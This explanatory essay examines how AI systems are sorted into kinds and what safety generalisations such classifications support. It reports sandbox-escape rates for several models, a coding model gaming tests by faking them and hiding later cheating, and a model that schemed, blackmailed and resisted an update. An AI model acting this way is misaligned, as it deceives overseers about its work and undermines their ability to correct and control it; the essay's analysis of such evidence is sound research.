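# Classifying AI systems into kinds, and what safety claims such classifications can support

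## What it means to sort AI systems into kinds

Researchers, companies and lawmakers sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into kinds. Writers on AI safety speak of *tools*, which do a job when a person uses them; *oracles*, which only answer questions; *agents*, which choose actions to bring about outcomes; and *simulators*, which imitate the people and processes behind their training text. Lawmakers have a category for high-risk systems, and developers group their models into families that share a name. A classification, also called a taxonomy or typology, is a set of kinds with rules for assigning systems to them.

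People usually sort AI systems into kinds to reduce the testing they need. Nobody can try a system in every situation it will meet, so people use its kind to infer its likely failure modes, the ways it can go wrong, such as inventing facts or pursuing an unintended goal. Examples of this reasoning include "It only answers questions, so it can't do damage by itself" and "Its sister model passed the safety tests." Some of these inferences are sound and some are very bad, and telling them apart takes a few concepts, most of them older than AI.

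### Definition, assignment and generalisation

A statement that uses the word "agent" may be a definition, an assignment or a generalisation. A *definition* fixes what the word covers, as in "an agent is a system that selects actions in order to bring about outcomes". The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1984) pointed out that a way of sorting "is not true or false". A definition can be awkward or useless, but no observation will show it to be mistaken. An *assignment* places a particular system in the class ("this chatbot is an agent") and can be wrong. A *generalisation* attributes to the members of the class some property that the definition leaves out ("agents conceal their errors"), and it can be wrong even when every assignment behind it is right.

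Confusion arises when people treat the assignment of a system to a kind, or a generalisation about that kind, as being as certain as the definition. Changing the definition can change which of these needs evidence, but it doesn't reduce the overall burden of proof. If a tool is defined as a system without goals of its own, then "tools do not pursue goals" is true by definition, but it may be very hard to find out whether a given product is a tool. If a tool is instead defined as any software that waits for instructions, anyone can check whether a product is one, but "tools do not pursue goals" becomes a generalisation that needs evidence.

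Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is a product built on a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 the task of designing a prototype operating system, and over eight days more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code until they had one that boots. When the model runs inside software that lets it act, as it did here, it clearly fits the definition of an agent above, because it selects actions to bring about an outcome. The same model fits the definition much less well when it answers one question in a chat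 window, so a classification has to specify what is being classified.

An evaluator who knows only that a model is an agent can predict rather little about how often it will go out of bounds to finish a task. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox: 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. All five were acting as agents, yet their rates differ more than twelvefold. Knowing that a model belongs to the Mythos family hardly helps, since that family has both the highest and the lowest rates.

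A different generalisation about the same family did hold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. "Like previous models", Mythos 5.2 showed pervasive failures of judgment in research work, such as citing literature of only shallow relevance and overrating the novelty of small variations. So one failing persisted across versions while another mostly went away. Whether a class supports a generalisation seems to depend on the property, and perhaps no class supports generalisations about every property.

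Developers themselves use a system's kind to draw conclusions about its safety. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping a user with misuse. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, which announced the first pair, it concluded that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the two share an underlying model. This classification is about as secure as any can be, because it comes from the developer, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version likewise describes Fable and Mythos as "two configurations" of one model. Outsiders still have to take it on trust, because the first pair's architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods are undisclosed, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*.

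Products with the same underlying model plausibly misbehave to a similar degree, but this generalisation does not cover every request. Filters in Fable 5.2 screen each request, and when they block one about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, according to Help Net Security). Measurements of Mythos 5.2 do not describe the older model's replies.

### What people sort by

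The Fable example depended on behaviour in one place and on a shared model in another. Most schemes sort by some mix of design, behaviour, descent and use.

Design covers how a system works and how its makers produced it. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) reviews the common divisions. Symbolic systems manipulate symbols by rules of logic, while adaptive systems use statistical methods to learn from data. Adaptive systems are divided further by how they learn. Supervised learning uses examples with known answers, unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning works by trial and reward, as when the program AlphaGo played millions of games of Go against itself. The symbolic and adaptive classes overlap, since hybrid systems combine neural networks with symbolic knowledge.

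Sorting by behaviour means grouping systems by what they do under test, such as separating a narrow system that excels at specific tasks from a general one that performs across a broad range. Sorting by descent means grouping models when one came from another through further training, merging or shared starting weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that product names and version families do not establish continuity, and that shared training can make two models' results depend on each other without preserving behaviour.

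The oldest way to sort artefacts is by use, which philosophers have long distrusted. They argue that an object's function does not settle its physical make-up, so kinds of artefact are not real kinds in the way that kinds of mushroom are. It also isn't clear that a folded chair, which nobody can sit on, still counts as a chair if chairs are defined by use. Ferrario (2025) argues in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI systems do form real kinds, each fixed by a technical function such as predicting individual credit risk. On this account, two systems of the same kind count as the same system if they also meet the same criteria of trustworthiness at compatible levels, whatever their physical make-up. A credit scorer can therefore remain the same system after retraining, which regulators of medical AI, for instance, have reason to want. But a safety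 argument can't use this sameness as evidence of trustworthiness, because somebody must already have measured how trustworthy both systems are before declaring them the same.

### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

A classification scheme also needs a form, whatever its basis. Mökander and colleagues studied how organisations decide which of their systems should fall under rules for AI, and found three forms.

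The Switch is a yes-or-no test that a system passes if it meets every requirement on a short list. One example is a 2020 definition from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, based on autonomy and the ability to adapt to context. It excludes a non-adaptive expert system that only organizes information for a human decision-maker. A definition from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, includes the whole political and economic environment around a system, so no one could use it as a Switch.

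The Ladder ranks uses by their potential for harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five rungs. The first requires no special measures, the second requires transparency or monitoring, the third requires approval before use, the fourth requires a live interface through which supervisors can watch the system at all times, and the fifth is a partial or complete ban. The people who classify a system may have reasons to choose a low rung, since a manager under pressure to cut costs will not want many risks flagged.

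The Matrix describes each system along several dimensions at once. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses four dimensions, each with subdivisions: context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. The dimensions interact, so a hospital's time-tracking software need not be a critical system even though health care is a critical sector. A Ladder is a Matrix with one dimension, and a Switch is a Ladder with two rungs.

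Mökander and colleagues judge a classification scheme by three criteria. It should be fit for purpose, covering neither too much nor too little. It should be simple and clear, so that a non-expert can apply it with little effort. It should also be stable over time, so it should not rely on features that will soon be obsolete. Their verdicts are as follows.

| | Fit for purpose | Simple and clear | Stable over time |
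|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Often not: a single line across a continuous range tends to fall in the wrong place | Yes | Depends on the requirements; capabilities last longer than techniques |
| Ladder | Yes: someone weighs the risks of each use | Less so: each use needs a risk assessment first | Yes: it does not depend on any technology |
| Matrix | Yes, for choosing precautions | No | Doubtful: the categories shift as the technology does |

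No form is best on every test, and the choice depends on what the organisation wants. A scheme could pass all three tests even if the systems in each class behaved nothing alike. Two systems on the fourth rung both have serious potential for harm, because that is how the rung is defined, but they may cause it in entirely different ways. This hardly matters for deciding which systems get extra oversight, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the next system on that rung will fail.

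### Kinds of system and kinds of failure

A list of failure types differs from a list of system types, because one system can fail in many ways and systems with little else in common can fail in the same way. People easily confuse the two lists because they name systems after their failures ("a deceptive model") and then assume the name identifies a kind of system.

Legal research tools show what goes wrong when people confuse assigning a system to a kind with generalising about that kind. Some vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucination (confident output without a basis in fact) because the tools retrieve passages from a legal database before drafting an answer. Reynolds recounts that Magesh and colleagues, in a preregistered study published in 2025, found that tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The products were correctly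 classified as retrieval tools, but the generalisation that retrieval tools do not hallucinate was false.

The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers on more than 60% of queries, which is a different class of failure from citing a case that does not exist. An omission leaves out a case that decides the matter, and a reader cannot detect this from the text alone. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example in which lawyers catch 99% of fabricated citations but the application omits a controlling authority on 20% of requests, so a fifth of the finished memos are still defective. The vendor could fairly say that fabrication was under control, but a client who was told "the memos are reliable" would have been told something false. A safety claim therefore has to specify the type of failure as precisely as the system it covers.

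### Grue, and the same riddle in a benchmark

Even if a system is assigned to the right kind and the failure is precisely named, we are still generalising from examined cases to unexamined ones. Goodman (1983) showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that we can never tell from the examined cases alone which generalisation to draw.

Goodman's example is an invented colour word, *grue*, defined using some future date. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour to be grue.) Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet an emerald first examined after the date would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Examining more emeralds before the date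 does not help decide between them, since each new one counts for both.

Nobody doubts which prediction to make, but it is hard to say why, because the two inferences have exactly the same form. Appealing to past regularities doesn't explain the difference, since "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." A property or class is *projectible* if observed cases of it are good evidence about unobserved ones, as "green" is and "grue" is not. Goodman's stricter version applies the term to hypotheses. A hypothesis is projectible if it has at least one case in its favour, none against it and some still undecided, and if it prevails over every conflicting hypothesis that also meets those conditions. The choice between rivals depends on *entrenchment*, which is a word's record of use in past predictions. This favours "green", which has a long record, over "grue", which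 has none.

That answer gives limited help with AI, where many of the words for kinds are new. Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as enough, and applies the riddle to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers score their models. Suppose a model does well on a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the text needed to answer it. An evaluator can describe the success as "general legal reasoning", as "answering legal questions about supplied text", or as "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions fit every score, but they support different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding current law, comparing sources and citing them. Adding a thousand questions of the same type may not help the evaluator choose between the descriptions, just as finding more green emeralds would not settle the original riddle.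 A different sort of observation can help, such as a sample of the lawyer's actual requests, or a test that deliberately varies a feature on which the success is suspected to depend.

Reynolds therefore treats projectibility as a property of a particular inference, not of a benchmark. The same score can be good evidence about performance on further questions of the same type but poor evidence about performance in professional work, so Reynolds proposes auditing each step of an argument that relies on a benchmark score.

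Names for kinds of AI system raise the same problem, but here the odd-looking hypothesis sometimes fits later evidence better. Before November 2026, the sandbox results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 fitted the hypothesis "Mythos models go outside the sandbox in a fifth or more of these scenarios". They fitted "Mythos models released before November 2026 do so" equally well, though that looks as contrived as grue. Mythos 5.2 then went outside the sandbox in only 3.1% of scenarios, which contradicts the first hypothesis but is consistent with the second. Unlike emeralds, models come out in new versions, and a developer can change a model's behavior between releases while keeping the name.

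There are four views of when classifying an AI system as an X justifies the claim that it will not fail in way Y. On the inductive view, the members of the class already examined must be good evidence about the rest. On the falsificationist view, some possible observation must be able to show that a claim about the class is wrong. On the practical view, a classification should be judged by the purpose it serves, such as deciding which systems get extra oversight, and a different purpose may call for different classes. On the design view, classes should follow from how the systems are built, because construction limits what a system can do and therefore how it can fail.

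## The inductive view: a good classification is one that predicts

On the inductive view, a classification is good if it supports reliable generalisations. It reduces the need for testing only if members of a class share properties beyond those in the definition. If they don't, someone who learns that a system belongs to the class learns nothing new about how it will fail, however clear the definition is.

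### Mill's real kinds

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave this idea its classic form in 1843. Mill observed that any property can define a class, but the members of most classes share little beyond that property. White things, for example, share only their whiteness and whatever follows from it. Samples of phosphorus share far more than the few properties by which chemists recognise them, and chemists keep finding more. Mill called a class like phosphorus a Kind. As Magnus recounts in *John Stuart Mill on taxonomy and natural kinds* (2014), a Kind has "an indeterminate multitude of properties not derivable from one another".

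Requiring that the properties not be derivable excludes many impressive-looking classes. For example, AI systems with no internet connection form a class that may be very useful but isn't a Kind. They cannot send email, look up today's news or copy themselves to a distant server, but these limits all follow from the lack of a connection.

Kinds would be useful to safety evaluators. A chemist who heats one sample of phosphorus can expect other samples to react the same way, because the properties chemists use to identify phosphorus go with many others. If some class of AI systems were a Kind, its members would probably share failures that nobody had yet thought to test for. Evaluators who found such a failure in one member would have good reason to look for it in the rest, which a list of test results alone would not give them.

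A classification can be easy to apply and still predict little. *Naturalizing Kinds* (Khalidi, 2013) cites Mill's example of an artificial scheme, in which Linnaeus sorted plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Anyone can count these, but plants with the same number have little else in common.

Magnus points out that Mill separated two questions that later writers tend to merge. The first is whether a class belongs in a scientific classification, which depends on whether it supports a greater number of general statements than rival classes would. The second is what makes those statements true. Mill thought that for Kinds there was no deeper cause to find, and that the properties of phosphorus, for example, simply occur together. The inductive view needs only an answer to the first question, but an evaluator who also knows why a pattern holds can better judge when it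 will stop holding.

M. H. Towry objected in 1887 that people make all classes, so the class of horses exists in nature no more than the class of white things does. Magnus replies on Mill's behalf that we would then have no more reason to generalise from samples of phosphorus than from samples of "phosphorus-or-sandwiches". In 1888 Fabian Franklin and Christine Ladd Franklin explained why properties go together, which Mill had left unexplained. Either general laws connect the properties, as those of sodium may follow from its molecular constitution, or the objects have what the Franklins called "community of origin", as the members of a species do. Two language models further trained from the same starting weights have a community of origin in nearly the literal sense. The Franklins could also keep Mill's idea that the members of a kind share more properties than anyone has listed, since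 a common origin may produce any number of shared properties.

### Quine on similarity

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, begins by asking what confirms an induction and takes up a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so it should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. By the same logic, a vendor could count every ordinary chatbot that invents a court case as evidence that retrieval tools never invent one. Quine related the puzzle to Goodman's grue, and grue to people's innate flair for kinds.

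According to Quine, people start with innate standards of similarity, which work well enough in daily life but are often superficial. These standards give colour a lot of weight, though it matters very little in the sciences. As a science matures, scientists adopt different standards. In Khalidi's summary, chemists come to compare samples by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by common ancestors or, better, common genes. A chatbot's tone may be a similarly superficial basis for comparing AI systems. Two assistants that answer in the same friendly tone seem alike to users, but tone is among the easiest things for a developer to change. It is still unclear which standard should replace it. Matching errors, shared ancestry and similar training data are all candidates, and they could well group the same models differently.

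Quine expected mature sciences to stop needing the notion of a kind once scientists could say exactly what makes things similar. Khalidi disagrees, and seems to be right, because groups that scientists pick out by identical molecules or genes still support predictions. On the inductive view, that is enough to make them kinds.

### Boyd's property clusters

The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory, like the Franklins' reply, uses causes to explain Mill's kinds. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon 2015) gives the example of dogs, which mostly have four legs, two eyes and one mouth because of shared ancestry, similar development and similar surroundings. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog.

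Boyd defines such a kind by the cluster of properties and the mechanisms together, and lets researchers remove a property or a mechanism from the definition when a prediction fails. Some individuals will be borderline cases. The cluster and the mechanisms may also change over time, as they do in an evolving species.

Knowing the mechanism behind a disease can help a doctor predict its symptoms, response to treatment and course. In multiple sclerosis, as de Canson describes it in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, immune cells attack myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and leave plaques that impair signalling. Plaques on the optic nerve cause loss of vision, and plaques in the brain or spinal cord appear on scans. Drugs that dampen immune activity help many patients, and disability increases as the damage spreads. "Fever of unknown origin", by contrast, groups patients only by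 a symptom. "Systems that hallucinate" is probably a similar class, since one model may invent a fact because the truth was missing from its training data and another because its training rewarded confident guesses.

Boyd counted almost anything that makes properties recur together as a mechanism, so we can look for mechanisms in how developers make AI models. One candidate is shared training data, since models that learned from the same web pages may repeat the same errors, whichever company built them. Another is a shared objective. If several developers reward the answers that human raters like, their models may all come to flatter users, even if they were trained on quite different data. Shared starting weights could have the widest effects, because a model trained further from an existing one starts with everything that model had learned, along with its gaps and bad habits.

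Evaluators can test these hypotheses against each other. If a failure appears in models that share data but have different objectives, and not in models that share an objective but have different data, the data is the more likely cause. A model can also belong to several clusters at once, sharing its factual errors with one group of models and its flattery with another. That would explain why a class can predict one property well and another poorly.

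In de Canson's example, smoking may cause lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another, and these are different diseases because different processes sustain them. Similarly, two models that share data or weights have a common history, which is a reason to expect that the same process sustains a failure in both. But that process is in the trained model, and it may differ between the two.

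Ereshefsky and Reydon object that Boyd's theory omits kinds that scientists use with success. Microbiologists build a family tree of microbes from a genetic marker, usually require 70% genetic similarity before they call a group a species, and then compare as many other traits as they can. The 70% threshold comes from observation rather than theory: it is where similarity in genes and similarity in observable traits tend to coincide. Although the scheme requires no assumptions about mechanisms, it is the most widely accepted way to classify microbes, which make up most of life.

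Genes raise a different difficulty because biologists identify them partly by their role in making some product of the cell. Several disconnected stretches of DNA may contribute to one product, and one stretch may contribute to several. The members of such a kind share a function but no single cluster of physical properties. The same is true of many classes of AI system. Credit scorers, for example, all do the same job, but developers can build them in many ways.

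Ereshefsky and Reydon also object that the theory's emphasis on similarity admits kinds that science rejects. An AI example might be "models released in 2026". Their training data ends at similar dates and their developers borrow one another's methods, so some of their shared properties have common causes. But few researchers would include the class in a taxonomy.

These complaints count more against Boyd's theory as a definition of a kind than against the inductive view. Magnus suggests reading property clusters as an account of what holds many kinds together, though not all. On that reading, a kind without a mechanism is not a counterexample. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) lists rival theories, including one that defines kinds as the groupings that best support inductive and explanatory practices. By that standard, the microbiologists' threshold needs no further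 justification, and "models released in 2026" is as good a kind as the predictions it supports. Without a mechanism, though, an evaluator has little idea when the pattern will stop holding.

### Kinds of artefact

Dogs, diseases and phosphorus occur in nature, but AI systems are artefacts, and philosophers have long doubted whether artefacts form real kinds. Ferrario examined AI systems using a framework from the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, in which two artefacts belong to the same kind if they have the same *function*. They are technologically the same artefact if they also share an *operational principle* and a *normal configuration*. The operational principle is the set of rules by which the parts work together to achieve the purpose, and the normal configuration is the arrangement of parts that people commonly agree best embodies that principle. An aeroplane and a rocket are both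 in the kind "flying artefacts", but they work on different principles.

AI systems meet the requirement about function, given a narrow enough description of their function. "Makes predictions" is too broad, because it would put systems for medical risk scoring, matchmaking and military targeting into one kind. Ferrario instead specifies what a system predicts, recognises or generates and what it uses to do so, and can add further detail, down to the type of neural network. Each added detail defines a smaller kind within the previous one.

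The other two requirements are hard to meet. Systems that share a function don't all share a single operational principle, because what counts as working correctly depends on the norms of the place where people use them. They usually lack a normal configuration too. Electric kettles vary little in layout, but many spam filters and chatbots follow no patent or industry standard as whole systems.

Ferrario's repair uses trustworthiness in place of the operational principle. Each system has a profile of commitments, such as keeping its accuracy above 90%, and every construction that meets them equally well counts as normal. In a toy version, accuracy of 90% or more gives a trustworthiness level of 1, accuracy from 70% up to 90% gives 0.5, and anything lower gives 0. Two systems that err in 1% and 9% of cases then have the same level and can count as identical, although the second fails nine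 times as often. In another of Ferrario's examples, two parcel-sorting machines run on different deep learning models but count as the same because their overall levels match. Knowing which parcels one machine misroutes may not help the warehouse predict which ones the other will misroute.

This is reasonable for Ferrario's purpose, which is to settle when an AI system remains the same system. It doesn't settle which systems will fail in similar ways, and for that question it hardly matters whether the objects are natural. Boyd (1991) argues in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* that even social kinds should be treated like natural kinds where they are important in explanation or induction. In *Inductive Kinds*, the philosopher John Pollock uses the term "inductive kinds" for both natural kinds and artefact kinds that work similarly. Artefacts may even have an advantage over species, whose ancestry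 biologists have to reconstruct. A developer can look up which data and starting weights two of its models share, although outsiders often can't.

### Scoring a scheme

How well a classification predicts is something we can measure. Suppose evaluators test 100 systems and find a certain failure, say inventing sources, in 20 of them. Someone who knows only this total, and has to guess whether one of the systems has the failure, faces an uncertainty that information theory measures in bits:

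H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of systems that fail. The formula gives 1 bit when half of them fail, as with a fair coin, and 0 when all or none do. For p = 0.2 it gives 0.72 bits.

Now suppose that two schemes each divide the systems into two classes of 50.

| | Failures in one class | Failures in the other | Average uncertainty left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.59 bits | 0.13 bits |
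| Scheme B | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.72 bits | 0 |

Under scheme A, the failure rates are 36% and 4%, which correspond to 0.94 and 0.24 bits of uncertainty, with an average of 0.59. Learning a system's class therefore removes about 18% of the original uncertainty on average, which may sound modest given that the failure is nine times as common in one class as in the other. Under scheme B, both classes have the same 20% failure rate as the whole collection, so learning a system's class doesn't help. Only A helps predict the failure, although B's definitions might well be clearer and neither scheme's definitions are true or false.

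The score applies to one failure at a time, so Scheme B might do very well on flattery but not on other failures. A classification into Mill's Kinds would give information about many failures with no obvious connection to each other, including some that nobody had in mind when they drew it up.

A scheme that puts every system in its own class gets a high score because it leaves no uncertainty about these 100 systems, but it predicts nothing about the next one. Searching through many schemes can also inflate the score. A random division into halves would separate the failures at least as unevenly as 18 to 2 about once in 11,000 tries, so a researcher who tries tens of thousands of arbitrary divisions can expect to find a few that look as good as A by luck.

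The evaluators therefore have to test scheme A on the next 100 systems. They fix its rules of assignment in advance and write down its forecasts of 36% and 4%. Each forecast then gets a score of −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake adds a lot of bits. Suppose that 20 of the new systems fail and that each class again contains 50 systems. Forecasting 20% for every system, without classifying them, would score 0.72 bits on average. If the failures divide 16 and 4, A's forecasts average 0.67 bits, and the scheme has kept part of its advantage. If they divide 10 and 10, A's forecasts average 0.89 bits, and the evaluators would have done better to ignore the classes.

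### When designers change the object

Induction relies on unexamined systems resembling examined ones. But AI developers often work hard to make new systems different, and the developers of the next 100 systems may have read the results for the first 100.

Ferrario treats retraining as redesign. Retraining can range from adjusting the same type of model with new data to changing the problem that the model solves. In one of Ferrario's hypothetical cases, two hospitals buy copies of the same tool for finding small fractures in X-rays. One hospital retrains its copy often, on varied and carefully chosen data, while the other retrains rarely, on poorer data and without proper checks. The copies start out equally trustworthy, but one becomes more trustworthy than the other. What the first hospital learns about its copy soon stops being good evidence about the other, though both still have the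 same name.

Natural kinds can change, so change alone doesn't defeat the inductive view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* cites rapidly mutating micro-organisms, which require new systems of classification. *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala, 2025) focuses on the path along which a kind develops rather than its stable state, and its cases include cancer and the rise and fall of nations. Similarly, a class of AI models might support a prediction about a trend even if it supports none about a fixed rate. Successive Mythos models went outside the sandbox at a falling rate, which looks more like a path than a lasting property, though three versions are weak evidence of a fourth version's rate.

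Changes caused by the classification itself are harder to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for the social sciences, where people may change their norms and practices because they have been classified. Similarly, once evaluators report that a class of models has some failure, the models' developers have a reason to train it away, so the best-documented generalisations may be among the first to stop being true.

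An evaluator can better judge whether a generalisation will hold for a new version by tying it to the mechanism that seems to sustain it. For example, if the claim is that models with certain starting weights repeat a certain error, the evaluator can check whether the developer started the new version from different weights or trained it specifically against the error. If so, the old results count for much less and the evaluator has to test again. A claim about all models that share a product name gives the evaluator nothing comparable to check.

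## The falsificationist view: a classification must be able to fail

The philosopher Karl Popper rejected the inference on which the inductive view rests. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he argued that seeing any number of white swans does not justify the conclusion that all swans are white. Nor can we defend induction by saying that it has worked so far, because that argument is itself inductive. But a single black swan contradicts "all swans are white" by deductive logic. Popper therefore asked only that scientific theories be able to turn out wrong: "it must be possible for an empirical scientific system to be refuted by experience."

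A theory is *falsifiable* if it rules out some possible observation. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because astronomers could have refuted it during the eclipse of 1919 by finding that starlight did not bend near the Sun as predicted. He contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one by saying that each needed to prove that he dared to do it. *Thinking in Predictions* gives an everyday example, the belief that everything happens for a reason. This belief fits whatever happens, so nobody can use it to tell what to expect.

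Popper called a theory *corroborated* if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, and insisted that corroboration describes only past tests and gives no assurance about future ones. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that, if corroboration has no bearing on the future, we have no reason to act on a well-tested theory rather than an untested one. Popper answered that it is rational to choose the best-tested theory, though we can't call it reliable. That answer seems too weak for deciding whether to release an AI system, because an evaluator who follows Popper strictly can reject bad generalisations about a class of systems but has no grounds for trusting the ones that survive testing. In practice, most people who demand falsifiability still rely on induction.

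### What a typology has to rule out

The demand for falsifiability applies to a typology's generalisations, together with its rules for assigning systems to classes, not to its definitions. For example, "Tools do not conceal their errors" is falsifiable only if we can tell that a program is a tool without first checking whether it conceals errors. Biologists argued for years over whether Popper's criterion suits classifications of species.

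Many generalisations about AI systems concern rates, which no single observation can contradict. Popper proposed that researchers handle statements of probability by deciding in advance to treat very improbable results as refutations. Suppose an evaluator claims that agents conceal an error in at least 5% of tasks. If that is true and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no concealment in 100 tasks is at most 0.6%. An evaluator who had set a threshold of 1% and saw no concealment would have to give up the claim. However, no number of honest agents would refute the claim that some agents conceal their errors.

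### How a typology escapes refutation

Suppose again that a tool is any software that waits for instructions, and that someone claims tools do not conceal their errors. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a counterexample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, often cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. It was working on tasks people had given it, so it counts as a tool, and the claim is false.

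If a coding assistant cheats, a defender of the typology can reply that it was never a real tool. That reply makes honesty part of the definition of a tool, so nobody can tell whether the next coding assistant is a tool until they know whether it cheats. Popper anticipated this move. He allowed scientists to change their definitions, provided they treated the altered theory as new and tested it from scratch.

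The defender might instead add a subclass, claiming that tools that can edit their own tests may cheat but other tools do not. This is a better response, because anyone can check whether a program has permission to edit its tests, and the new claim could turn out to be false. But the evidence counts against it. In its safety report on the model, which the supplement quotes, Anthropic found that Sonnet sometimes modified tests but more often just returned the values the tests expected, which a model can do without editing anything. The defender could then add another subclass for programs that can see the expected values. Popper accepted such additions only if they made a theory easier to test. If each one only accommodates the latest failure, the scheme ends up with about as many classes as systems.

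Finally, the defender can restrict the claim to systems that do not exist yet. "Mature tools will not conceal their errors" can't have any counterexamples for now. The restriction may be sincere and the claim may be true, but nobody can use the claim to decide anything about a product on sale today.

These moves can also protect a claim that some class is dangerous. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) discusses the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people, would secretly plot against its makers. Critics had argued that language models show no sign of hidden plotting and that their training could not produce it. Ruthenis agrees with them about language models, but takes this as evidence that such models "are not AGI-complete", meaning they lack something general intelligence requires. The dangerous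 class contains systems that think as humans do, so a model that never plots does not belong to it and can't be evidence against the fear.

Besides this reassignment, the essay makes a falsifiable claim that the properties that make language models safe are the ones that limit their abilities, so developers who remove the limit will remove the safety too. In the discussion that followed, Ruthenis said it would count heavily against this claim if a model much like existing ones regularly worked out new theory in the course of an engineering job, across most fields, and stayed as safe as before. *A Bear Case*, a later essay by Ruthenis, also forecasts that none of the methods then known would lead to AGI.

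Models have improved a lot since 2023, as Fable 5.2's prototype operating system suggests, and the claim is now harder to defend. A defender might say that today's models no longer count as language models in the 2023 sense, because developers now train them so differently. That reply would need a test for what counts as a language model that doesn't depend on how the systems turned out. Defenders of the simulator typology can avoid refutation in a similar way, by attributing any behaviour to a character that the model is imitating.

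### The dispute over "stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the clearest recent use of Popper's demand in an argument about AI. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they report, say its work will destroy the world. They criticise a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect classify AIs as minds with alien drives and generalise about what powerful minds of that kind do.

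Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory predicting a hostile superintelligence also predict something we can check in weaker systems, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have declared each surprise compatible with their views after the fact.

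The online supplement offers evidence from existing systems. Besides Sonnet's cheating, it lists an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed, blackmailed and tried to write self-propagating malware, and several models that chose to let a person die in a test scenario rather than undergo an update. It also lists the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and chatbots that fed people's delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what we would expect from "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that every one of them is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

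Barnett and colleagues are right that blackmail, cheating and flattery are familiar human vices, and that the six cases are poor evidence of anything alien. But "human drives" is hardly a more precise hypothesis. People are kind, cruel, honest and deceitful, so the hypothesis would have fitted a list of generous acts just as well. By the standard they apply to the book, their alternative needs to rule something out. They say that the harmful behaviours are rare, as they are among people, but they don't say how rare.

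Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have replied to the essay directly, but others have defended them. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points to behaviour with no obvious human counterpart, such as a GPT-4o persona that was obsessed with spirals and got users to post about them on Reddit. The supplement also has odder examples than its six main cases, including a Claude model that repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These examples are better evidence for the alien hypothesis. But nobody had said beforehand what would count as alien, and a determined opponent could find human precedents for an obsession with spirals.

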